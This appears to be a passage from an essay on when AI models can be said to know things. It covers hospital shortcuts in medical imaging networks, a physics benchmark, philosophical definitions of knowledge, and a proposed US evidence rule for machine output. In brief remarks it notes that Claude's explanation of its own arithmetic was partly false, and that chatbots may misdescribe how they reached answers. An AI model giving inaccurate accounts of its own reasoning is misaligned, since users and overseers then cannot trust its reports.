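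The retinal result is less open to this suspicion. Poplin and colleagues scored the networks' predictions of sex separately for the British and American patients, so recognising which group a photograph came from couldn't have raised the score. But the training photographs came from the same two sources, so nobody had tested the networks on a new source comparable to Indiana.

The race predictions are harder to judge. They carried over to other hospitals more fully than the pneumonia network's success did, but they too seem to depend partly on how hospitals take X-rays. A model that relies on a practice most hospitals share can pass a test at a new hospital.

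### What an explanation adds to a good record

A good record shows that a model was right under the conditions of the test. We can expect it to stay right under new conditions if whatever its success depended on still goes with the right answer there. Explanation matters partly because it identifies what the success depended on, so people can check whether that link will hold before they rely on the model somewhere new.

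For a reliabilist, this is a case of the generality problem in which patients are at risk. "Detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays" and "detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH" both describe what the network did, but its success rate was much higher under the second description. Discovering the shortcut gave people a good reason to use the narrower one.

Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at more hospitals might never expose. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since doctors use these tubes everywhere, the network might score well in every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Someone who knew about this shortcut would know to test the network on untreated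 patients.

The same reasoning applies to facts that language models recall. If a model had scored perfectly on capital cities in 2018, nobody could have told from the score that Kazakhstan was about to rename its capital. But someone who knew that the model's weights no longer changed could have predicted which kinds of answer would go out of date.

An explanation that nobody has tested is weak evidence, though. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was plausible but at least partly false, and a map that highlights the optic disc is consistent with many explanations. The hospital explanation is convincing because Zech and colleagues changed how much could be inferred about the diagnosis from the hospital, and the network's scores changed as they should if the explanation were correct.

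### Chess concepts recovered from AlphaZero

People sometimes accept a success long before they discover the basis for it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games, and people could see that it won without having to explain its moves.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

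Four players is a very small group, and people can improve at a type of puzzle through practice without grasping the concept behind it. But if the grandmasters did learn something new, AlphaZero contained a pattern that a person could learn and use, not just a long list of good moves.

AlphaZero was no better at chess after the grandmasters' lesson. If it knew anything about those positions, it already knew it before the lesson, which only let people share some of that knowledge. It is also unclear how well the grandmasters could put the concepts into words. They may have learned to recognize them on the board more than to explain them.

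Unexplained success is unusually easy to trust in chess, because the rules don't change from one tournament to the next and everyone accepts the result of each game. The concepts behind AlphaZero's play are useful to people who want to play better, but no one needs them to judge whether its strength will last.

### When the answer key is wrong

Testing is harder when the model may be better than the people who mark its answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one within about a day. The researchers supplied values for the physical quantities where necessary, so that each answer was a number or list of numbers that was hard to guess.

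OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for writing programs and searching the web, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without web search it got 46. The one problem it failed in both tests, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

At first, the researchers thought Astra had made several other errors. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists who had written the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right in every case.

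A score based on the original answer key would therefore have understated how reliable Astra was. Someone had to recheck the physics to find out who was right. Such checks usually begin with a disagreement, so they can miss a mistake that the model and the specialist both made.

Each model attempted the full set only once in each condition, and Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, rests on the view that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. This is true, but a badly flawed calculation is unlikely to produce an unpublished answer with many digits by luck. The number is therefore good evidence that Astra calculated correctly in this case, but weaker evidence that the same method would work on a slightly different problem.

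Some weaker models' mistakes show why the method matters. One problem concerned black holes in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, but its formulas need changing before they apply to four. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used them unchanged. On a five-dimensional problem, the same formulas would have given the right answer, and only the models' working would have shown that their method would fail in four dimensions.

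Unlike the retinal networks, Astra can write out its reasoning for physicists to check. A sound derivation also includes the assumptions the answer depends on, so physicists can tell under what conditions the answer should still hold.

### How far broad testing can go

A hospital should usually prefer a model that has done well at fifty varied hospitals, even if nobody knows why, to one that has a persuasive explanation but has done well at one hospital. A model that relied on a single hospital's metal marker would probably have done badly at the others. A persuasive explanation is weaker evidence, because people can think of one for almost anything. Doctors who insisted on a full explanation would also have to ignore a lot of useful evidence.

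Broad testing works best when the tests cover the model's conditions of use, someone can establish the right answers, and those conditions stay much the same. Chess meets all three requirements, but medical imaging often doesn't, even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The network scored 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The first score was plainly a poor guide to the second, though the passage of time may not explain the whole drop, because the sets overlapped in time and may have differed in other ways.

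Past testing can't include a disease, scanner or treatment that doesn't exist yet, but an explanation can still help. If engineers know that a model relies on image brightness, they can predict that a scanner with different brightness settings may cause errors, and test it before any patient depends on the result. They can't do this for every possible change, and they may have identified only one of several features that matter. Beyond that, the best they can do is keep checking the model's answers against what later happens to patients, which works only if they find mistakes soon enough to correct them.

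Someone other than the model can supply the explanation. Zech and colleagues' network had no access to the fact that it was using the hospital as a shortcut, but a doctor who has read the study has good reason to trust the network on some X-rays and not on others. The discovery gives the network itself no new reason for its answers, so it wouldn't change an internalist's view of the network.

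## Which standard should decide whether a model knows

The same model can know a fact under one definition of knowledge but not under another. A doctor can work out when to rely on a pneumonia network without deciding whether it knows anything about pneumonia.

### Five definitions and their tests

Fierro and colleagues restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. Four of them involve belief. On their account, a model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany if its confidence in Berlin is high compared with its confidence in Hamburg or Munich. A high probability for the whole sentence isn't enough, because models give fairly high probabilities to most grammatical sentences. In the table, *p* is the fact in question.

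| Definition | A model knows *p* if | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and whatever follows from it, without contradiction | Ask about *p*, its consequences, and claims that would rule it out |
| Justification | *p* is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | Check the model's confidence, then find training text that states *p* or sound reasoning that leads to it |
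| Knowledge bank | *p* is in the model's store of known facts | No useful test yet |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Trace *p* to a text, and show that the model can tell reliable texts from unreliable ones |
| Correct prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about *p* and about the relevant things that follow from it | Ask about relevant consequences only, and tolerate some errors |

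The true-belief definition comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who thinks that knowledge needs no justification as long as we are strict about what a belief is. A lucky guess isn't knowledge because it isn't a belief, and it isn't a belief because it doesn't belong to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three conditions:

1. The model believes *p*.
2. If *q* follows from *p*, the model believes *q* as well.
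3. The model believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

Nobody fully meets the second condition. To meet it, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems no mathematician has thought of. A tester can only sample the consequences, so whether a model passes depends partly on which ones the tester picks.

The justification definition doesn't require the model itself to have the justification, because researchers could supply it by tracing the answer to a training document. An internalist wouldn't accept that. An answer can also be easy to interpret but badly supported. If researchers discovered that a model answers "Sweden" because Lindgren is a Swedish-sounding name, they would understand the answer but wouldn't have found much of a justification for it. The proposed test is stricter than the definition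 here, since it requires a text that states the fact or reasoning that establishes it.

The knowledge-bank definition is an attempt to make Timothy Williamson's view of knowledge testable. Williamson holds that knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other ingredients, and that we should explain belief in terms of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues add the idea of a store from which known facts can be extracted. If the store is the whole model, the model knows whatever it outputs, which makes the definition useless. The definition would be more interesting if models kept what they know in a separate component, but Fierro and colleagues don't know of anyone who has found one, and they recommend using the other definitions.

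The virtue definition follows Linda Zagzebski. She describes a judge who follows procedure perfectly but convicts the wrong man, perhaps because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge acted well, but that is not why the result was right. This resembles Sosa's archer and the two gusts of wind, except that Zagzebski also requires a good motive. It is very unclear what would show that truth was a model's only motive. A probe that separates reliable from unreliable training texts would show that the model has information about reliability, but not that it believed anything because of that information.

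The prediction definition draws on J. L. Austin, who connected knowing with being able to make correct and relevant assertions about a subject. It resembles the true-belief definition but does not require a model to cover every consequence, which would be impossible. Someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and that may depend on what the model is for.

### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights against three of these definitions. It answered correctly that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The model therefore failed the true-belief test, because those two answers together imply that *p* (platypuses are mammals) is false.

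The same model passed the prediction test, because the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is true of nearly all mammals. It also passed the justification test. When asked to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it defined mammals, listed the features platypuses share with other mammals, and said that platypuses count as mammals even though they lack some of the usual features.

The failure may be due more to the question than to the model. People accept generalisations like "mammals don't lay eggs" and "birds fly" even when they know of exceptions, and a zoologist answering quickly might also say no. If the model's answer was such a generalisation, it didn't contradict anything. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a fairer question.

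It is also doubtful that the model passes the test for justification. It had already answered yes to a yes-or-no prompt, and it produced the explanation in response to a different prompt. The explanation may be sound without describing the computation that produced the original answer. Fierro and colleagues point out that someone needs to verify the steps, but verification shows only that the steps are correct, not that the model's belief is based on them.

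One could add a control by asking the model to explain step by step why the platypus is *not* a mammal. If it did so just as confidently, its first explanation would be poor evidence of justification. That explanation would be better evidence if the model instead objected that platypuses produce milk, because the reasons would then at least constrain what it could assert.

Fierro and colleagues meant the example as a simple illustration, and a few questions to one small model can't establish much about models in general. But the example shows why researchers should state which definition of knowledge they are using before reporting that a model knows a fact.

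### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. They asked whether language models know things now, and whether they could in theory:

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models know things now | 11% | 34% |
| Models do not know things now | 54% | 31% |
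| Models could know things in theory | 24% | 55% |
| Models could not know things in theory | 33% | 21% |

Most of the others were undecided or gave unclear answers. The percentages make the result look more precise than it is, since only about 13 of the computer scientists thought that models know things and about 12 thought that they don't. The respondents were judging the models of 2024 or earlier, and their answers don't show what the general public thinks.

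Only 7 percent of the computer scientists and 22 percent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, though some of the others may have been thinking of animals. Both groups were more divided on whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. A different definition for non-humans was favored by 33 percent of philosophers and 44 percent of computer scientists, while 30 percent and 34 percent wanted the same one.

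When they rated the five definitions, 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. The justification definition had the support of 47 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists. The two groups split most clearly over true belief, which 52 percent of the computer scientists accepted and 49 percent of the philosophers rejected. Among the philosophers, 60 percent also rejected the prediction definition and 84 percent rejected the knowledge bank definition.

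Fierro and colleagues think the groups disagree about models because they hold slightly different definitions of knowledge. That is plausible, since someone who thinks true belief is enough will more readily say that a model knows something. But two people can agree that knowledge requires justification and still disagree about whether a model has any.

The survey's wording may also have affected the responses. The statement about true belief left out the requirement that beliefs fit together logically. The statement about prediction used the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal. Williamson's supporters might reject the knowledge-bank statement because it is a poor paraphrase of his view.

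The most popular definition overall was intellectual virtue, but nobody yet knows how to test for it in a model. A majority of philosophers rejected the prediction definition, which is closer to what language model researchers measure.

### Five kinds of evidence

Anyone judging whether a particular model knows a fact needs a standard they can apply. The table compares five candidates, assuming the model's answer is true. A *closed* model is one whose developer keeps its weights and training data private.

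| Standard | What it requires | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly excludes | Can outsiders apply it to a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | The same answer in every wording, and compatible answers to related questions | A birthplace that the model always guesses from the person's name | A fact that the model can recall in one direction but not in reverse | Yes |
| A record of reliability | Correct answers to nearly all questions of the same kind | "No" to every question about whether an obscure chemist won a Nobel Prize | A fact that the model remembers well, among many others that it guesses wrongly | Yes, if they have the right answers |
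| Stated reasons | A sound justification on request | A guess followed by an eloquent defence | A remembered fact for which the model can't give any evidence | Yes, but they can't check whether the reasons produced the answer |
| An identified mechanism | A common internal cause behind the answers that depend on the fact | A falsehood that someone edited into the model and that later came true by luck | A fact whose mechanism nobody has found | No |
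| A traced source | A sound document that influenced the answer | A fact from a good source, if the model would have absorbed a hoax just as readily | A fact learned from thousands of texts, or a new result that no text states | No |

Whether some of these count as mistakes depends on one's theory. An internalist, for example, might be happy to exclude a fact if the model can't give any evidence for it.

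The standard for whether a model knows a fact should not require that anyone has discovered the mechanism or source behind it. If a model has a mechanism for recalling that Paris is the capital of France, it had that mechanism before researchers found it. Nor can a model lose knowledge because its developer stops publishing its weights. Finding the mechanism can be excellent evidence that a model knows something, but failing to find it is weak evidence that the model doesn't, especially if nobody outside the company could look.

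For a closed model, the best available standard is probably consistency combined with reliability, which works better than either alone. GPT-4's answers about birthdays, for example, were right much more often when they were consistent. A tester also needs questions on which likely shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as where a Peruvian with a Swedish-sounding name was born. If the model gets these right and usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, there is a good case for saying it knows the facts it gives.

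This standard would miss hidden knowledge, which shows up in a model's internal scores but not in its answers. It would also be of little use for a new result. When a model produces the first proof of a theorem, its record on easier problems is a reason to read the proof, but the proof is much better evidence. So stated reasons can be essential in mathematics even though they can be optional for facts like the names of capital cities. The reasons people want to know who knows what help explain this difference.

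### Knowing as being a good informant

The British philosopher Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), starts by asking what the concept of knowledge is for. People need true beliefs about their surroundings but can't find out everything for themselves, so they need to identify others who can tell them. Craig argues that the concept of knowledge developed from this need, and that calling someone a knower identifies them as a good informant.

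Suppose a traveller wants to learn whether a river is safe to cross. A good informant must be within reach, able to tell her, and likely enough to be right for her purposes. The traveller must also be able to recognise this person as a good informant. A villager who is always right about the river is no help if the traveller cannot distinguish that villager from others who have an opinion.

On this view, internalists and reliabilists both have a point, because good reasons and a good record can each help us recognise an informant. Norman the clairvoyant has neither when he forms his belief about the President, so nobody would have reason to ask him. If people checked a hundred of his beliefs and found them all true, they would start asking him, even if he still couldn't explain his power.

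Users could recognise a language model as a good informant in the same way. They don't need it to describe its computation if they can find out how often it is right on questions like theirs. This leaves open how often it must be right.

One argument from Craig's view is that the answer depends on the stakes:

1. To credit a model with knowledge is to flag it as a good enough informant for some purpose.
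2. What is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake.
3. So whether we should credit it with knowledge depends partly on the cost of a mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much the stakes can matter. Suppose that checking an answer costs *c* and always reveals the truth, while acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. If the model is right with probability *r*, relying on it without checking costs (1 − *r*)*L* on average. Relying on it is therefore cheaper than checking when

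*r* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If checking an answer takes five minutes and a mistake would waste fifty, skipping the check saves time on average only if the model is right more than 90 percent of the time. If a mistake would waste 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, the model needs to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. A model that is right 96 percent of the time would be good enough only in the first case.

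Philosophers often discuss this idea using a story that Keith DeRose published in 1992. A man remembers that his bank is open on Saturdays. It seems fine to say that he knows this if he only wants to avoid a queue on Friday. It seems less clear that he knows if being wrong would make an important cheque bounce, though his memory is just as good. However, David Rose and colleagues tested such stories on people in many countries, and reported in 2019 that they found little evidence that the stakes affect whether people say someone knows something.

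Craig's own view also gives the argument only partial support. People recommend informants to others whose needs they can't predict, so it is useful to have a word for informants who are good enough for almost anyone. He thinks this made the concept of knowledge depend less on any one inquirer's needs, a process he calls *objectivisation*. The resulting standard would be high but fairly stable, which might help explain why we won't say that someone *knows* her lottery ticket will lose.

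### Whether this changes the subject

An obvious objection is that all this is about trust, not knowledge. Suppose two people ask the same model for the boiling point of a solvent, one for a crossword and the other before heating the solvent in a laboratory. The model runs the same computation and gives both the same correct answer, so it would be strange if it knew the boiling point in one case but not in the other.

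There are also other cases in which trust and knowledge don't go together. A spy may know exactly where the documents are and still be an untrustworthy source. According to Radford, Albert knew the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, but his lack of confidence would have put most people off relying on him. A good thermometer also deserves our trust, even though it knows nothing.

A defender of varying standards can reply that the model's state is the same for both users and only the standard for applying the word "know" changes, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. This removes the contradiction, but "Does the model know?" then has no answer until someone specifies a standard, so the critic still doesn't have the answer they hoped for.

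Craig answers the thermometer example by distinguishing informants from mere *sources of information*. A tree is a source of information because someone can learn its age by counting its rings, but it doesn't tell anyone anything. An informant takes part in the inquiry, and can often see why a person is asking and mention something useful that she didn't ask about.

Chatbots behave more like informants than tree rings do. If a user asks for the boiling point of a solvent and mentions an open flame, a decent model's reply will include a warning that the vapour could catch fire. Craig's distinction doesn't settle whether the model is really cooperating or only producing the words that a cooperative person would. That dispute is much the same as the one over whether chatbots literally answer questions.

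The objection holds for the calculation, which determines when to rely on an answer without using the concept of knowledge. It is weaker against Craig, who used the need for informants to explain where that concept came from, not to define knowledge as whatever a particular user can rely on. It is probably clearest to judge whether a model knows something without considering the stakes, and to consider them when deciding whether to act on its answer without checking.

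### Scientists and opaque simulations

Before language models existed, scientists already had to decide how to treat results that nobody could fully explain. A climate or galaxy simulation may involve far more calculations than a person could follow in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *essentially epistemically opaque* if people, because of their nature, can't know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified.

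In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that scientists can be justified in believing such results anyway. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is roughly that a scientist's belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They look for evidence of reliability in four places:

- *Verification and validation.* Does the program solve its equations correctly, and do its results agree with measurements?
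- *Robustness.* Do the results survive changes to the simulation's assumptions?
- *Track record.* How well have this method and similar ones worked before?
- *Expert knowledge.* What do people who understand the subject and the methods make of the simulation and its results?

This is more than a count of correct answers. It needs to be, because scientists often run simulations to study things they can't observe, such as the inside of a star, so they may have no known answers to check the results against.

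Durán has since extended the idea to other algorithms. In 2021 he and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can have good grounds for trusting an opaque medical AI system's results if there is enough evidence that it is reliable. They added that a justified belief in a result isn't enough to justify acting on it, because doctors still have to consider what is best for the patient. This distinction sensibly keeps the question of whether a doctor knows something separate from the stakes of acting on it.

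A climate scientist can't follow every step of a simulation but usually understands the equations it is meant to solve. Nobody has written down such equations for recognising pneumonia, though, so a trained neural network can't be verified in the same way. The evidence then depends more on validation and track record, and the network that recognised its hospital would have done well on both if nobody had tested it at other hospitals.

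Computational reliabilism also concerns the *scientist's* belief. It can explain how an astronomer gains knowledge by running a simulation without implying that the simulation knows anything. Someone who thinks models only pass on or reveal information could accept the theory. To argue that a language model knows something, a reliabilist would have to apply the theory to the model's own beliefs, if it has any.

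### A proposed rule for American courts

The problem is more immediate in court, where a jury may have to decide someone's liberty on the basis of a machine's output. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be helpful to the jury, to rest on sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods reliably. The rule covers conclusions an expert reaches using AI, but it may not apply if nobody calls an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

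Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, and his report explains why the usual safeguards don't help much here. A lawyer can cross-examine a human expert but not an AI process. (A lawyer could put questions to a chatbot, but its replies would be more output from the same system, and they might misdescribe how it reached its answer.)

The committee therefore proposed Rule 707 to stop people from avoiding Rule 702's requirements for experts by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. An early version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied those requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except for the output of "basic scientific instruments".

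The public could comment on the proposed rule from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Some critics worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without a human expert, and Roth replied that existing rules already allow this.

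They also disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need a supporting expert to be admissible. Some thought it should, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026 the committee preferred a compromise that would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that showed a low error rate.

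Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, a court should usually find that a party offering output from a system nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert explains how the system was trained and validation studies or other evidence establish that it makes few errors. So the draft would start from something like a demand for an explanation, but would let a record of reliability make up for the lack of one.

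This is a reasonable compromise, partly because the draft note is fairly specific about what makes a record relevant. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether the system was tested in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A judge who applied these questions to the pneumonia network would want results from hospitals other than the two that supplied its training images. The questions are also a practical response to the generality problem, since a judge who decides whether circumstances are "sufficiently similar" is in effect deciding which description of the process matters. The draft doesn't specify how similar the circumstances must be or how low the error rate must be.

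The rule would govern what evidence a jury may hear, not whether a machine knows anything. Even after admitting the evidence, the judge should consider warning jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The rule also wouldn't apply to facts a court can accept without proof, which would probably include the capital of France.

Rule 707 may never take effect. Furman reports that the committee decided in May not to release the new draft for public comment until it had consulted experts in technology and law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version can take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether it needs the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a lawyers' group. Law360's *Judiciary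 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

For now, a party that offers AI output without an expert may have to satisfy only the rule on authenticity, which can require showing that a process "produces an accurate result". This standard of proof is much lower than the one for experts, because the party needs only enough evidence that a jury could find the process accurate.
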